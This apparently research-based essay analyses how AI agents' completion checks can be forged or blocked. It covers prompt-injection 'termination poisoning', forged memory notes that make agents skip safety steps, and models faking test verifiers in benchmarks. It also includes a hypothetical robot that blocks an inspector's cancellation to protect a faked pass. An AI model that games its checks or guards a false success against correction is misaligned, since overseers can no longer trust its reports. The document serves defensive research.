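Planted text is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction or trusted fact. The attacker doesn't have to alter the check, but the text works only if something that reads it helps decide when to stop. A note on the warehouse wall can't change what the parcel camera reports. But in Claude Code's /goal command, a second model judges success from the transcript, so planted text in the transcript also reaches that model.

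### LoopTrap: keeping agents at work

In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied termination poisoning, their term for planted text that persuades an agent its task is unfinished. Their attacker knows what type of task the agent has and can put text in at least one source the agent will read, such as a web page, shared document or plug-in. The attacker cannot see the agent's instructions, memory or model weights, and cannot change the text during a run. The attacker aims only to waste resources, not to steal data or change the answer.

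The agents had no fixed completion check. Each one reasoned, used a tool, read the result and repeated this until it judged that it had finished. Xu and colleagues report that most working systems stop in a similar way. They consider outside checks such as unit tests more robust, but limited to tasks with verifiable results.

In the first experiment, they built agents on eight language models and gave them 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that call for skills such as web browsing and handling files. They wrote ten kinds of planted text, which fall into four classes:

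- false reports of how much of the task is complete
- appeals to biases, such as deference to authority or reluctance to waste past effort
- changes to the apparent structure of the task, such as circular requirements
- praise or scores that encourage the agent to continue

Each model ran every combination of task and planted text five times, for 3,000 runs per model. The planted text multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average, with model averages ranging from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Praise was the most effective kind of text, with an average of 2.71. Some texts failed completely, and three of the ten slightly shortened Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs.

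The second experiment used LoopTrap, a program that adapts the text to its target:

1. It gives the agent four trivial questions, each with and without a planted instruction, to find out which kinds of pressure prolong its work.
2. It chooses a suitable kind of text, writes three versions for the task, scores them and plants the best one.
3. If the attack fails, it reads the record of the run, diagnoses the failure and tries again, up to three times in each round.
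4. It turns successful texts into templates for later attacks.

With 20 rounds for each pairing of agent and task, LoopTrap multiplied the number of steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most. The average of 2.33 for fixed text includes all ten kinds, good and bad, so a fairer comparison is the average of 2.61 that Xu and colleagues got using only the best fixed text for each agent. LoopTrap found a text that at least doubled the steps in 86.3% of pairings, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed text.

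LoopTrap needs more access than a reader might assume from the threat model. It cannot change its text during a run, but it reads the record of each failed run before the next attempt. A real attacker would probably have to practise on a similar agent.

The tools were also simulated, returning plausible generated results for each task instead of real pages. This avoided problems such as dead links and made it easier to attribute extra steps to the attack. On the real web, however, an agent would first have to come across the planted page. The experiments measured added work, not whether the answers were still correct, and they did not show that any agent would run forever. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

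Agents were harder to mislead on tasks with objective completion criteria. Text posing as an authoritative instruction multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology tasks but by only 1.68 on mathematics. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to check a mathematical answer for itself. If the answer satisfies the equation, the agent can easily dismiss a note that the work is incomplete. The same note is harder to refute when the agent is researching a historical question, because it can always consult another source.

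The pattern has exceptions. Xu and colleagues count scientific research among the open-ended tasks that are easier to attack, but praise multiplied the steps by only 1.68 on science tasks, compared with 3.71 on history tasks. Still, the results suggest that a fixed completion check would protect an agent from this kind of text. The agent would no longer rely on its own sense of whether it had done enough, so an attacker would have to interfere with the check.

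### The evidence for forged completion

The closest measured case of a forged pass involves an agent's memory. Many agents save notes about past work and consult them later. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted false notes recording that a required safety step was already complete, then added more notes that cited the first ones as precedent. The notes contained no instruction to skip anything. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully with a clean memory and unsafely with the false notes.

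The attack made an agent that imported medical records skip validation in all 50 trials with each of three language models. It was less effective on two other agents, both running on GPT-4o-mini, succeeding in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference to competing evidence. The medical agent had a simple choice between importing directly and validating first, and nothing it could see contradicted the notes. The question-answering agent could see two relevant passages, and the shopping agent three product listings.

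In a follow-up paper, *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) reworded the false notes to avoid suspicious phrases. The new notes fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 98% of trials, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 44%. Rahman and Kim think stronger models are more vulnerable because they better understand indirect hints that the work is done. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

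These attacks falsely mark one step of a simulated task as complete. The agents skipped that step and carried on, so the experiments don't show that a forged note would end a whole job.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that can make an attacking agent think it has completed its whole job. The defence diverts the agent to an isolated copy of the website that contains fake secrets. One of the attacker's eight possible goals was to read a secret file, so a fake secret could look like a completed mission. ARTEX, an open-source hacking system that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, even though its instructions told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In 20 of those 30 runs, it had no working attack at all. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret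 in 80 runs, although it used different software and instructions. Roh and colleagues did not measure whether ARTEX stopped earlier after finding a fake.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy computer system that generates new files and records as an attacking agent explores it. The decoy was tested on 15 web applications with four attacking models. Of the agents' 724 claims to have completed the task, 648 (89.5%) relied on evidence from the decoy. But the agents made about four claims per run, so accepting false evidence often didn't end the attack. The decoy was also designed to keep agents exploring, and it received half of their tool calls.

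In the same study, the defenders also tried to stop agents more directly, with words. They planted 13 lures in the web applications, including an instruction to abandon the task and report that there was nothing to find. The agents broke into the real application in 29 of 60 pairings of model and application, both without a defence and with all 13 lures in place. A bare claim that the work is over therefore seems much weaker than false evidence that fits what the agent is trying to do.

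### Stuxnet's recording of normal readings

The best-known physical precedent is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, which are very sensitive to gas pressure. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes how an early version of Stuxnet could raise the pressure while the control room saw normal readings:

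1. The malware took over the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges, and placed itself between the sensors and the legitimate control program.
2. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The recording reached the operators' screens, the alarm software and the control program.
3. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not leave.
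4. Separate pressure controllers should then have opened the exhaust valves. Langner believes that the malware changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal.

The replay was spoofing, and changing the calibration was tampering. The malware kept monitoring the real condition of the centrifuges, and Langner thinks it did so to end the attack before the damage became obvious.

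Langner explains that only Stuxnet's pressure attack used the replay. In the later attack on the centrifuges' speed, the malware suspended the control program, so any screen that got its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, repeats the common mistake of linking the replay to the speed attack.

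The review is right that a monitor fed with recorded data cannot detect the fault, and that someone needs an independent physical measurement, such as the machine's vibration. Langner makes a similar point about the speed attack, which staff might have heard if they had taken off their ear protection. (Random challenges are another defence, since an old recording won't contain the right response.)

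Stuxnet deceived operators and alarms that continuously monitored whether the plant was running normally, so its recording had to play for as long as the attack lasted. A completion check tests whether a job is finished, and an attacker may need to play a recording only once to fool it.

### The trade-off between forging and blocking

A designer can make a check harder to forge by requiring more proof, but each extra requirement gives an attacker another way to block a true pass. Suppose three cameras look into locker 14, and the attacker has to deal with each one separately:

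| Rule for a pass | Cameras to fool to forge a pass | Cameras to blind to block a true pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any one camera sees a parcel | 1 | 3 |
| At least two see a parcel | 2 | 2 |
| All three see a parcel | 3 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to four. If a pass requires *k* of *n* cameras, an attacker has to fool *k* of them to forge a pass or blind *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. Raising *k* without adding cameras makes a pass harder to forge but easier to block. Adding cameras can make both attacks harder, since with three of five, an attacker needs three cameras either way. But if all five send their pictures through the same cable, an attacker can forge or block a pass by tampering with that cable alone.

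Agents that judge their own success face a similar trade-off. Wang and colleagues also tested their decoys against Rouxii, an attacking agent designed to look for signs of deception. When Rouxii ran on GPT-5.4, 77.6% of its completion claims relied on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary attacking agent on the same model. But it used 39.6% of its tool calls on the decoy, slightly more than the ordinary agent's 37.7%. The two agents used different software, so Rouxii's focus on detecting deception may not fully explain these results.

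Careful agents can also be easier to keep running. In the LoopTrap experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 2.74 times as many steps when the planted text suggested that stopping would waste its earlier work, against an average of 1.95 across all ten kinds of text. Xu and colleagues link this to the model's tendency to produce thorough answers. Codex's instruction to count uncertainty as failure could create a similar weakness, because an outsider would only have to cast doubt on one requirement to keep the agent working.

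The trade-off holds only if the quality of the evidence stays the same. A check that relies on poor evidence can let forgeries through and also block honest work. Karamchandani and colleagues' filter for suspicious wording in an agent's notes rejected none of 326 genuine notes. When Rahman and Kim rebuilt the filter, it stopped almost none of their reworded forgeries and blocked between a third and a half of legitimate operations. In their tests, checking the notes against a separate log of the steps that had actually run removed both kinds of error.

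### What one forged pass is worth

The certainty rule makes a single forged pass more useful to the thief because the robot then ignores everything else it knows. Suppose the robot has dropped the parcel on the way to the locker and has good reason to suspect it. It assigns a probability of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, to the parcel having arrived. The thief wants the robot to stop searching.

First take a robot that weighs all its evidence and stops when its credence exceeds 0.999. As before, each positive camera report multiplies the odds by 99:

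| Forged reports | Credence when weighing all the evidence | Credence under the certainty rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 1 |

The thief needs three forged reports to stop this robot, but only one under the certainty rule. If the robot suspected a faulty camera, the thief would also have to fool another instrument.

The attacker's advantage is smaller when the robot already expects to have succeeded. Two forged reports are enough to raise a credence of 0.9 past the threshold. The certainty rule therefore helps an attacker most when the agent has strong evidence that the pass is false. The attacks on agents' memories fit this pattern, since they always worked on the agent with no competing evidence and only about half the time on the two that had some. The certainty rule in effect makes every agent act as if it had no competing evidence.

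It also reduces the attacker's risk of being caught, because the thief can put the photograph away after one pass, while Stuxnet's recording had to keep running.

The certainty rule can also make blocking more effective. If the thief covers the lens after a real delivery, the robot cannot reach a credence of 1, even if a scale under the locker registers the parcel's weight. Like Bostrom's paperclip agent, it may then keep checking for as long as it has resources. A robot that considered all its evidence could stop once the scale registered the parcel. A limit on time or steps would eventually stop either robot, but the one under the certainty rule would use its whole allowance checking a parcel it had already delivered.

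## What happens when a false pass cannot be taken back?

Once a false pass makes an agent certain that it has succeeded, the agent stays certain whatever it sees later. It dismisses complaints and contrary readings, has no reason to repair the failure, and passes the false report to other agents. The best fix is probably to let the agent keep whatever doubt its evidence supports and to penalize each further check, so that it has a reason to stop without being certain. A designer can also make the certainty expire or let someone cancel it, but attackers can then target the expiry or cancellation mechanism.

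### Why no evidence can lower a credence of 1

Suppose the robot's credence that the parcel is in locker 14 is 1, and it then makes an observation E, such as a scale under the locker showing no weight. Its new credence is

P(goal given E) = P(goal and E) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is the sum of P(goal and E) and P(no goal and E). The second term is 0 because it cannot exceed P(no goal), which is 0. So P(E) equals P(goal and E), and the robot's new credence in the goal after seeing E, P(goal and E)/P(E), is 1. This holds for every E to which the robot gave a probability above 0.

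The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same update in two steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The possibility that the locker is empty already has probability zero, so multiplying cannot raise it.

Allowing for unclear evidence doesn't help. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for learning from evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light, that shifts an agent's credences without making it certain of anything new. But Smith (2013) points out in a review of Michael Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties* that Jeffrey's rule can't lower a credence of 1 either.

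Many philosophers would object that the robot should never have reached credence 1. They accept regularity, the principle that only claims that could not be false should get credence 1. Bayesians disagree about whether rational belief requires this, and much of the dispute concerns infinite cases. For example, a spinner can stop at infinitely many exact points, so each point gets probability 0 even though the spinner will stop at one of them. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, names spinners and endless coin tosses as the most discussed examples, and Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, uses a lottery over all the natural numbers.

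A completion check can pass or fail, and the parcel can be there or not, so the robot could easily give each of the four combinations a positive credence. A designer who sets one of them to zero deliberately gives up accuracy to make the robot stop.

### Evidence the agent had ruled out

Suppose the robot is also certain that its vision is never wrong and that nobody takes parcels out of lockers. It then gives probability 0 to seeing the parcel on the floor, so Bayes's rule requires dividing 0 by 0, which is undefined.

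A program's next step may depend on an arbitrary choice in how the programmer wrote a test. Standard floating-point arithmetic returns the value "not a number", and any test of whether that value is above or below another number comes out false. The robot therefore starts work again if the programmer wrote "stay stopped if the credence is above 0.999", but stays stopped if the programmer wrote "resume if the credence is below 0.999".

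Broader definitions of conditional probability cover such events and allow a credence to fall from 1 to any other number. But the robot's existing credences don't determine which number, so the designer has to supply it in advance. A sensible choice would be the credence the robot would have had if the check had failed.

That would let a robot recover if it had misread "fail" as "pass", but not if it had accepted a forged pass, because then the check really did pass. The robot always thought that someone might hold up a photograph. It ruled out only the possibility that a photograph would pass the check without a parcel being there. If the forger confesses to holding up a photograph, the robot learns something it already considered possible, and its credence that the parcel is there stays at 1.

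### How far the belief outruns the evidence

Suppose that the robot finishes 60% of its jobs before the check runs. A finished job passes with probability 0.98, and an unfinished one passes by accident with probability 0.02. Out of 1,000 jobs:

- 600 are finished, and 588 of them pass
- 400 are unfinished, and 8 of them pass

A pass therefore justifies a credence of 588 ÷ 596, or about 0.987. The certainty rule rounds this up to 1, which looks harmless.

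Now suppose that someone fakes a pass in 20% of the unfinished jobs. That adds 80 false passes, and about 6 of the other 320 unfinished jobs still pass by accident. A pass now justifies a confidence of only 588 ÷ 674, or about 0.87. The robot is certain of every pass, although about one in eight is false.

The gap is wider when the job is hard:

| Chance that the job is finished before the check | Credence a pass justifies, no faking | 20% of unfinished jobs faked | 50% faked | Credence under the certainty rule |
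|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.987 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.925 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 1 |

A more accurate camera barely helps, because nearly all the false passes are fakes. Even if the software never passed an unfinished job by accident, the 0.87 would rise only to 0.88.

The difference between a credence of 0.87 and a credence of 1 matters when later evidence contradicts the first check. Suppose a second, independent check with the same error rates fails, and nobody has tampered with it. A failure is 49 times as likely if the parcel is missing, so the uncertain robot's credence drops from 0.87 to about 0.12. The certain robot's credence stays at 1.

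### Explaining the evidence away

Suppose two robots each believe there is a 1% chance that the scale under the locker is broken, that a broken scale always reads zero, and that a working one is always right. The scale reads zero. A robot with a credence of 0.87 that the parcel is in the locker concludes that it is probably missing, and raises its credence in a broken scale only to about 7%. A robot that is certain the parcel is there has ruled out a missing parcel, so it becomes certain that the scale is broken. It might report the scale for repair while the parcel lies on the floor, and it would then ignore the same scale on its next delivery.

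People can also keep a belief despite contrary evidence without breaking any rule of probability. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that this is rational if they have other assumptions to blame, which form a "protective belt" around the belief. But people can usually lose some confidence in the belief too. An agent under the certainty rule cannot, so it must conclude that a complaining customer looked in the wrong locker, is lying, or was robbed after the delivery.

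Current language-model agents don't hold any belief with a credence fixed at 1, but they can hold on to false beliefs about their own actions. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases from a simulated household in which an agent had ignored what it had just observed. They compared how strongly the model favoured each answer to yes-or-no questions about the situation before it acted, after it acted but before it saw the result, and after it saw the result. The agents had no strong view before acting but a strong, wrong one afterwards, and seeing the result weakened it only slightly. When the researchers added a true description of the situation to the record, the belief became correct, which a credence fixed at 1 would not have allowed, and the agents succeeded more often. Because the researchers selected only cases in which agents had ignored the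 evidence, the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Repairs that never start

A certain robot sees no gain in going back for the parcel, and any battery the trip uses counts as a loss.

Ordinary agents also fail to correct errors when they have evidence of them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out any runs in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake.

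In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It counted the message as sent to Alex, so it never asked again.

Claude Code's /goal command shows a milder form of the problem. If a session ends with a goal still active, Claude Code restores the goal when the user resumes the session. Anthropic states that it does not restore a goal already achieved. This includes a goal that the second model wrongly judged to be met. The user has to notice the error and set the goal again, but the agent can then go back to work, whereas a robot under the certainty rule would reply that it had already delivered the parcel.

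### What other agents inherit

A false pass can also mislead an agent that never saw the check. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). They froze agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, just after the agents had changed a database. They then separately varied whether the change was really there and whether the record reported success or failure. Another model took over and tried to finish the task.

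| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% of tasks completed | 45% |
| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

A false report of success therefore lowered completion by 17 percentage points. The successors didn't trust the report completely, however. When told the request had succeeded, they repeated it in 53% of runs where the change was missing, compared with 10% where it was present, whereas an agent that inherited certainty would never repeat the request. Some of the effect may come from the wording of the two reports, because only the failure message stated outright that no data had changed.

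The same researchers tested ways to correct a record in a second benchmark, where agents filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. In one version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The successor then got 44% of the next few open slots right, down from 50%. In another version, they left the error in the history and added a note explaining it. That raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note. The explanatory note also gave the correct value, so honesty wasn't the only difference. Still, someone who discovers a false pass would do better to mark it as false than to rewrite the history to hide it.

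A false report becomes harder to catch as it passes from agent to agent. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), each agent in a pipeline received only the previous agent's text. A check at the end reduced the share of false claims that survived from 60.7% to only 58.4%, because the intermediate agents had lost the information needed to verify the original claim. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents may keep repeating false evidence after the agent that introduced it has left. A forger who has obtained one false pass may therefore not need to stay to defend it.

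An agent can also save a false belief and rely on it later. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent wrote in its memory file that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers grew taller after the researchers erased the note.

### Nearly certain

The smallest fix is to set the credence to 0.9999 instead of 1, so that contrary evidence can lower it. With the error rates above, three failures on independent checks would lower it to about 0.08.

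But the robot then also has the paperclip agent's reason to keep checking. Moving its credence closer to 1 reduces the value of each further check, though never to zero, and makes the robot harder to correct. If its credence were one part in a trillion short of 1, the robot would need eight failed checks before it thought the parcel more likely missing than delivered.

The number is also still invented. If the evidence supports 0.87, then 0.9999 is a false belief as well.

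### A cost on each check

A designer can instead leave the credence at 0.87 and put a cost on checking. Another check is worth at most the remaining doubt multiplied by the stake, so the robot stops when

(1 − credence) × stake < cost of another check

Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.02 from that value. After a pass, a robot that accounts for the fakes still has a doubt of about 0.13, so it checks again. If a second, independent check also passes, the doubt falls to 0.003 and the robot stops.

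The robot checks more when more is at stake. If the parcel contains medicine worth 100 on the same scale, the robot needs two further passes instead of one. Even if the stake were a million times the value lost to each check, it would need only four, because each pass divides the doubt by about 49.

This keeps the main advantage of the certainty rule over a halt rule, which is that the agent stops because of its own calculation. It also leaves the robot open to correction. Suppose customers complain about 90% of missing parcels and 2% of delivered ones. A complaint after the robot has stopped raises its doubt from 0.003 to about 0.12, which is enough to send it back to look. This requires that the robot can still receive complaints after it stops.

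The method depends on a realistic estimate of how often people fake passes. A robot that assumes nobody fakes them will put its doubt at 0.013 after the first pass and stop at once, although the true figure is 0.13. The further checks also have to be independent of the first. Finally, the penalty is as hard to enforce on a powerful agent as the limits Bostrom considered.

### Certainty that someone can cancel

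A designer who still wants the robot to be certain could make the certainty temporary. Titelbaum's theory, as Smith explains it, allows a rational agent to lose a certainty if it forgets something or if the claim is tied to a time, as "it is raining now" is. For example, someone who rolls a six is certain of it that evening, but a year later may have forgotten the result and again give the six a probability of one in six.

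Smith objects that real memories fade gradually, while Titelbaum's rule seems to make the credence drop all at once. For a machine, a sudden drop at a set time is what the designer wants. But Titelbaum's theory would return the robot's credence to 0.6, where it was before the check, as though the camera had never reported anything. A better design lets the robot forget that the parcel arrived but remember that the check passed, which leaves its credence at 0.87, or lower if complaints have come in since.

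If passes expire but the robot isn't also penalized for checking, it still checks endlessly, with breaks. Expiry does mean that fake passes don't last as long, since the forger has to repeat the fake each time. But whoever controls the clock can now stop it to keep the robot idle, or advance it to keep the robot busy.

The alternative is to name an outside party, such as an inspector, who can cancel a pass. The cancellation should reset the robot's credence directly, because a robot that is certain has little reason to take advice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once or first let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the human wants, it gains by waiting because the human's choice gives it information. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and will do so only if it believes the human never makes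 a mistake.

Their robot is uncertain about human preferences rather than a parcel's location, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a return trip reduces the payoff by 0.3 and always succeeds, and the inspector orders one whenever a parcel is missing, but also after 5% of good deliveries. A robot with a credence of 0.87 that it delivered the parcel expects to gain about 0.08 by obeying. A robot that is certain it delivered the parcel expects to lose 0.015, because it believes every such order is a mistake.

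An inspector who can cancel passes gives attackers another target. They can forge a cancellation to keep the robot working, or block one to preserve a false pass. The robot itself may also have reason to block cancellations. The earlier robot, which scores plans by its later credence, gave the photograph 0.90 and carrying the parcel 0.60. If the inspector catches and cancels half of all false passes, the photograph's score falls to about 0.43 and the robot carries the parcel. But if the robot can keep the inspector away with extra effort that lowers the score by less than 0.30, faking scores higher again, and the robot has a reason to guard its fake after the check has passed.

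## How far can engineering make the check harder to fake?

Engineering can make a completion check much harder to fake, but no published method reliably stops an attacker who can read the check. The most effective measure so far is to run the verifier where the agent has no write access. In the most thorough test, this measure and up to fifteen rounds of repairs cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at faking the check from about 70% to 12%. The rate was still 63% when the model could read the verifier's code.

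A designer has seven main defences, and each leaves something open:

| Defence | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the verifier where the agent cannot write | Changes to the check, its tools or its result | False information in the work the agent hands over |
| Limit what the agent hands over | Doctored files that travel with the work | Tricks inside the files the check needs |
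| Read the state of the world | False reports by the agent | Records the agent can write, and steps that leave no trace |
| Demand a fresh random response | Old recordings and stored answers | Live relays, and fakes made on the spot |
| Hide the tests | Fakes built for one particular test | Fakes that work on most tests, and leaks |
| Require several checks | Fakes that work on only one of them | A weakness they share |
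| Have people audit the work later | Failures no test looks for | Jobs the auditors don't sample |

### Repairing a check one hole at a time

A designer might start by looking for ways to fake the check and blocking each one. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at a command line and a program checks the result. They told the models to pass the checks without doing the tasks, and did not show them the checks' code. The models faked the check on 323 tasks (16%).

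A model judged which passes were fakes. The researchers reviewed the first 49 tasks with a confirmed fake and found no mistakes, although this doesn't show how many fakes the model missed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, reports the same number of fakes, 3,632, but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) as vulnerable. Because the models were instructed to cheat, both figures reflect weaknesses in the checks, not how often models cheat without being told to.

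Many tasks allowed several different fakes. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or by replacing the tool that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these would have left the other two open, so Zhong and colleagues built a loop that keeps searching:

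1. A "hacker" model tries up to three times to pass the check without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" model studies the successful fake and edits the check to reject it.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If the honest work passes, the repair stays. If it doesn't, the loop discards the repair and the fixer tries again.
4. The hacker attacks the repaired check, until it fails three times in a row or the loop reaches its limit of ten rounds.

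Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the finished checks. To compensate for the hacker's weaker ability, the researchers let it read the check's code, which the tester could not. Fixers could also share repairs between tasks.

The success rate of fakes fell much further on KernelBench than on Terminal Bench. KernelBench tasks require programs that run on graphics chips and are both correct and faster than a reference program. The success rate of fakes based on published recipes fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line jobs. Without recipes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at faking the check fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench.

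KernelBench was the easier case because all its tasks use the same verifier. The researchers tested the final version of that verifier on one task, and its defences came from repairs on 13 others. On Terminal Bench, each task has its own tests, and the published recipes exploit the fact that the agent and the verifier use the same machine, which the loop could not change. One class of recipe replaces a tool that the tests rely on. Another leaves a program running in the background that overwrites the test when it arrives. This second class worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% after.

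The repairs also blocked some honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the researchers had saved effort by using a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. The final check rejected every honest program that the two stronger test models wrote, because it blocked a standard programming method that the reference solution didn't use. After the researchers showed the fixer one of the rejected programs, it relaxed the check. The relaxed check accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest programs and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and still stopped all the test attacks.

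### Running the verifier where the agent cannot write

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for flaws in a benchmark's scoring and use them to fake success. On nine of the ten popular benchmarks they tested, the fakes earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task.

BenchJack found 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes. For example, some benchmarks stored the answers where the agent could reach them, and some ran code that the agent had supplied. The two classes that most often allowed a working fake were running the agent and verifier in a shared environment and trusting output that the agent could alter. Neither required adapting the fake to individual tasks.

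After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, nearly all the original fakes stopped working. But when BenchJack was run again, the patches had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to those four benchmarks' design, which included features such as strong isolation and strict scoring rules. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. Patches were easy to get around where the agent and the verifier shared an environment.

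The remedy is to copy the agent's finished work to a clean machine and run the verifier there. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, does this at every step of a long project. In the parcel example, the camera's software would run on a computer that the robot cannot log into.

Zeng and colleagues added this separation to the hacker-fixer loop and ran it for up to fifteen rounds on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the hardening, and three stronger ones tested the result. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5, which made three attempts per task in each condition:

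| Share of attempts that passed | Original check | After separation | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes, without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Fakes, with published recipes | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Fakes, when the model could read the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Moving the verifier to a separate machine did far more against the published attack recipes than many rounds of repairs. It defeated most of them, because they depend on reaching the verifier's machine. With all the repairs but no separation, the recipes still worked in 82% of attempts.

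Separation did almost nothing against a model that could read the verifier. The model could see what the check would look for and prepare its files to match, so it didn't need to alter the check.

Separation also doesn't protect the last step, in which the agent reads the result. Benchmarks don't test this step because their results go to a scoreboard. Under the certainty rule, the result has to come back to the agent, and a robot that can edit its own code could still misread it, no matter how well the designer protects the camera.

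### What 63.1% means for a fixed test

The designer fixes a completion check before the work begins, so anyone who obtains its code can study it for as long as they like. Coding agents often have the tests in their working folder. Unless the designer has hidden the tests, the relevant row of the table for these agents is the one where the model could read the verifier.

The 63.1% is an average over very different checks. If every attempt had an independent 63.1% chance of success, Opus 5 would have got through at least once in three attempts on 95% of the tasks, but it did so on only 71.6%. So some hardened checks accept a fake nearly every time, while others withstood all three attempts. A designer who has just hardened a check doesn't know which kind it is. The loop stops early when its own hacker finds nothing more, but that hacker is the weaker model.

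More rounds helped, though less each time. The success rate of the model that could read the verifier fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The loop cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, so designers could afford many more rounds, but nobody has shown that the rate would approach zero.

These figures also limit how much confidence a pass can justify. In the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, the robot finishes 600, and 588 of those pass. Suppose it tries to fake all 400 of the others, and none pass by accident. If 12.1% of the fakes work, there are about 48 false passes, and a pass justifies a credence of 0.92 that the job is finished. If 63.1% work, there are about 252, and the justified credence falls to 0.70. The certainty rule sets the credence to 1 in both cases. This example does not estimate how often a real agent would try to fake a pass.

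### Limiting what crosses to the verifier

Once the agent can't reach the verifier, any attack has to come through the files the verifier receives. Zeng and colleagues call the list of these files the output specification. Their program makes the first version by running a reference solution and recording which files change. This version is deliberately broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder.

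One task, in which the agent had to correct a calculation in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, shows why that is risky. The verifier at first received the whole folder, including test files that the agent could have replaced. The fixer limited the transfer to the one file that needed correcting and added its own tests. The hacker then disabled the function that the tests used to compare numbers. After further repairs, the hacker supplied ready-made answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the run early. The fixer blocked each of these attacks in turn. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to cheat the final version, even though it could read the verifier. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, using a batch of attacks collected beforehand.

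Across the 102 tasks, hardening was much less effective when the fixer could not change the list. With that restriction, Opus 5's success rate when it could read the verifier was 86.6%, compared with 63.1% under the full method.

If the list of files to transfer leaves out one that the work needs, valid work fails the check. In another task, the agent had to write a program that classifies images, and the fixer limited the transfer to the files it expected. All 11 known solutions still passed, but a fresh solver then wrote a valid program that failed because it needed one more file, which was not transferred. The loop rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list. When the researchers removed all such safeguards for honest work, Opus 5's success rate at faking fell further, to 57.5%, but its honest work passed only 71.2% of the time.

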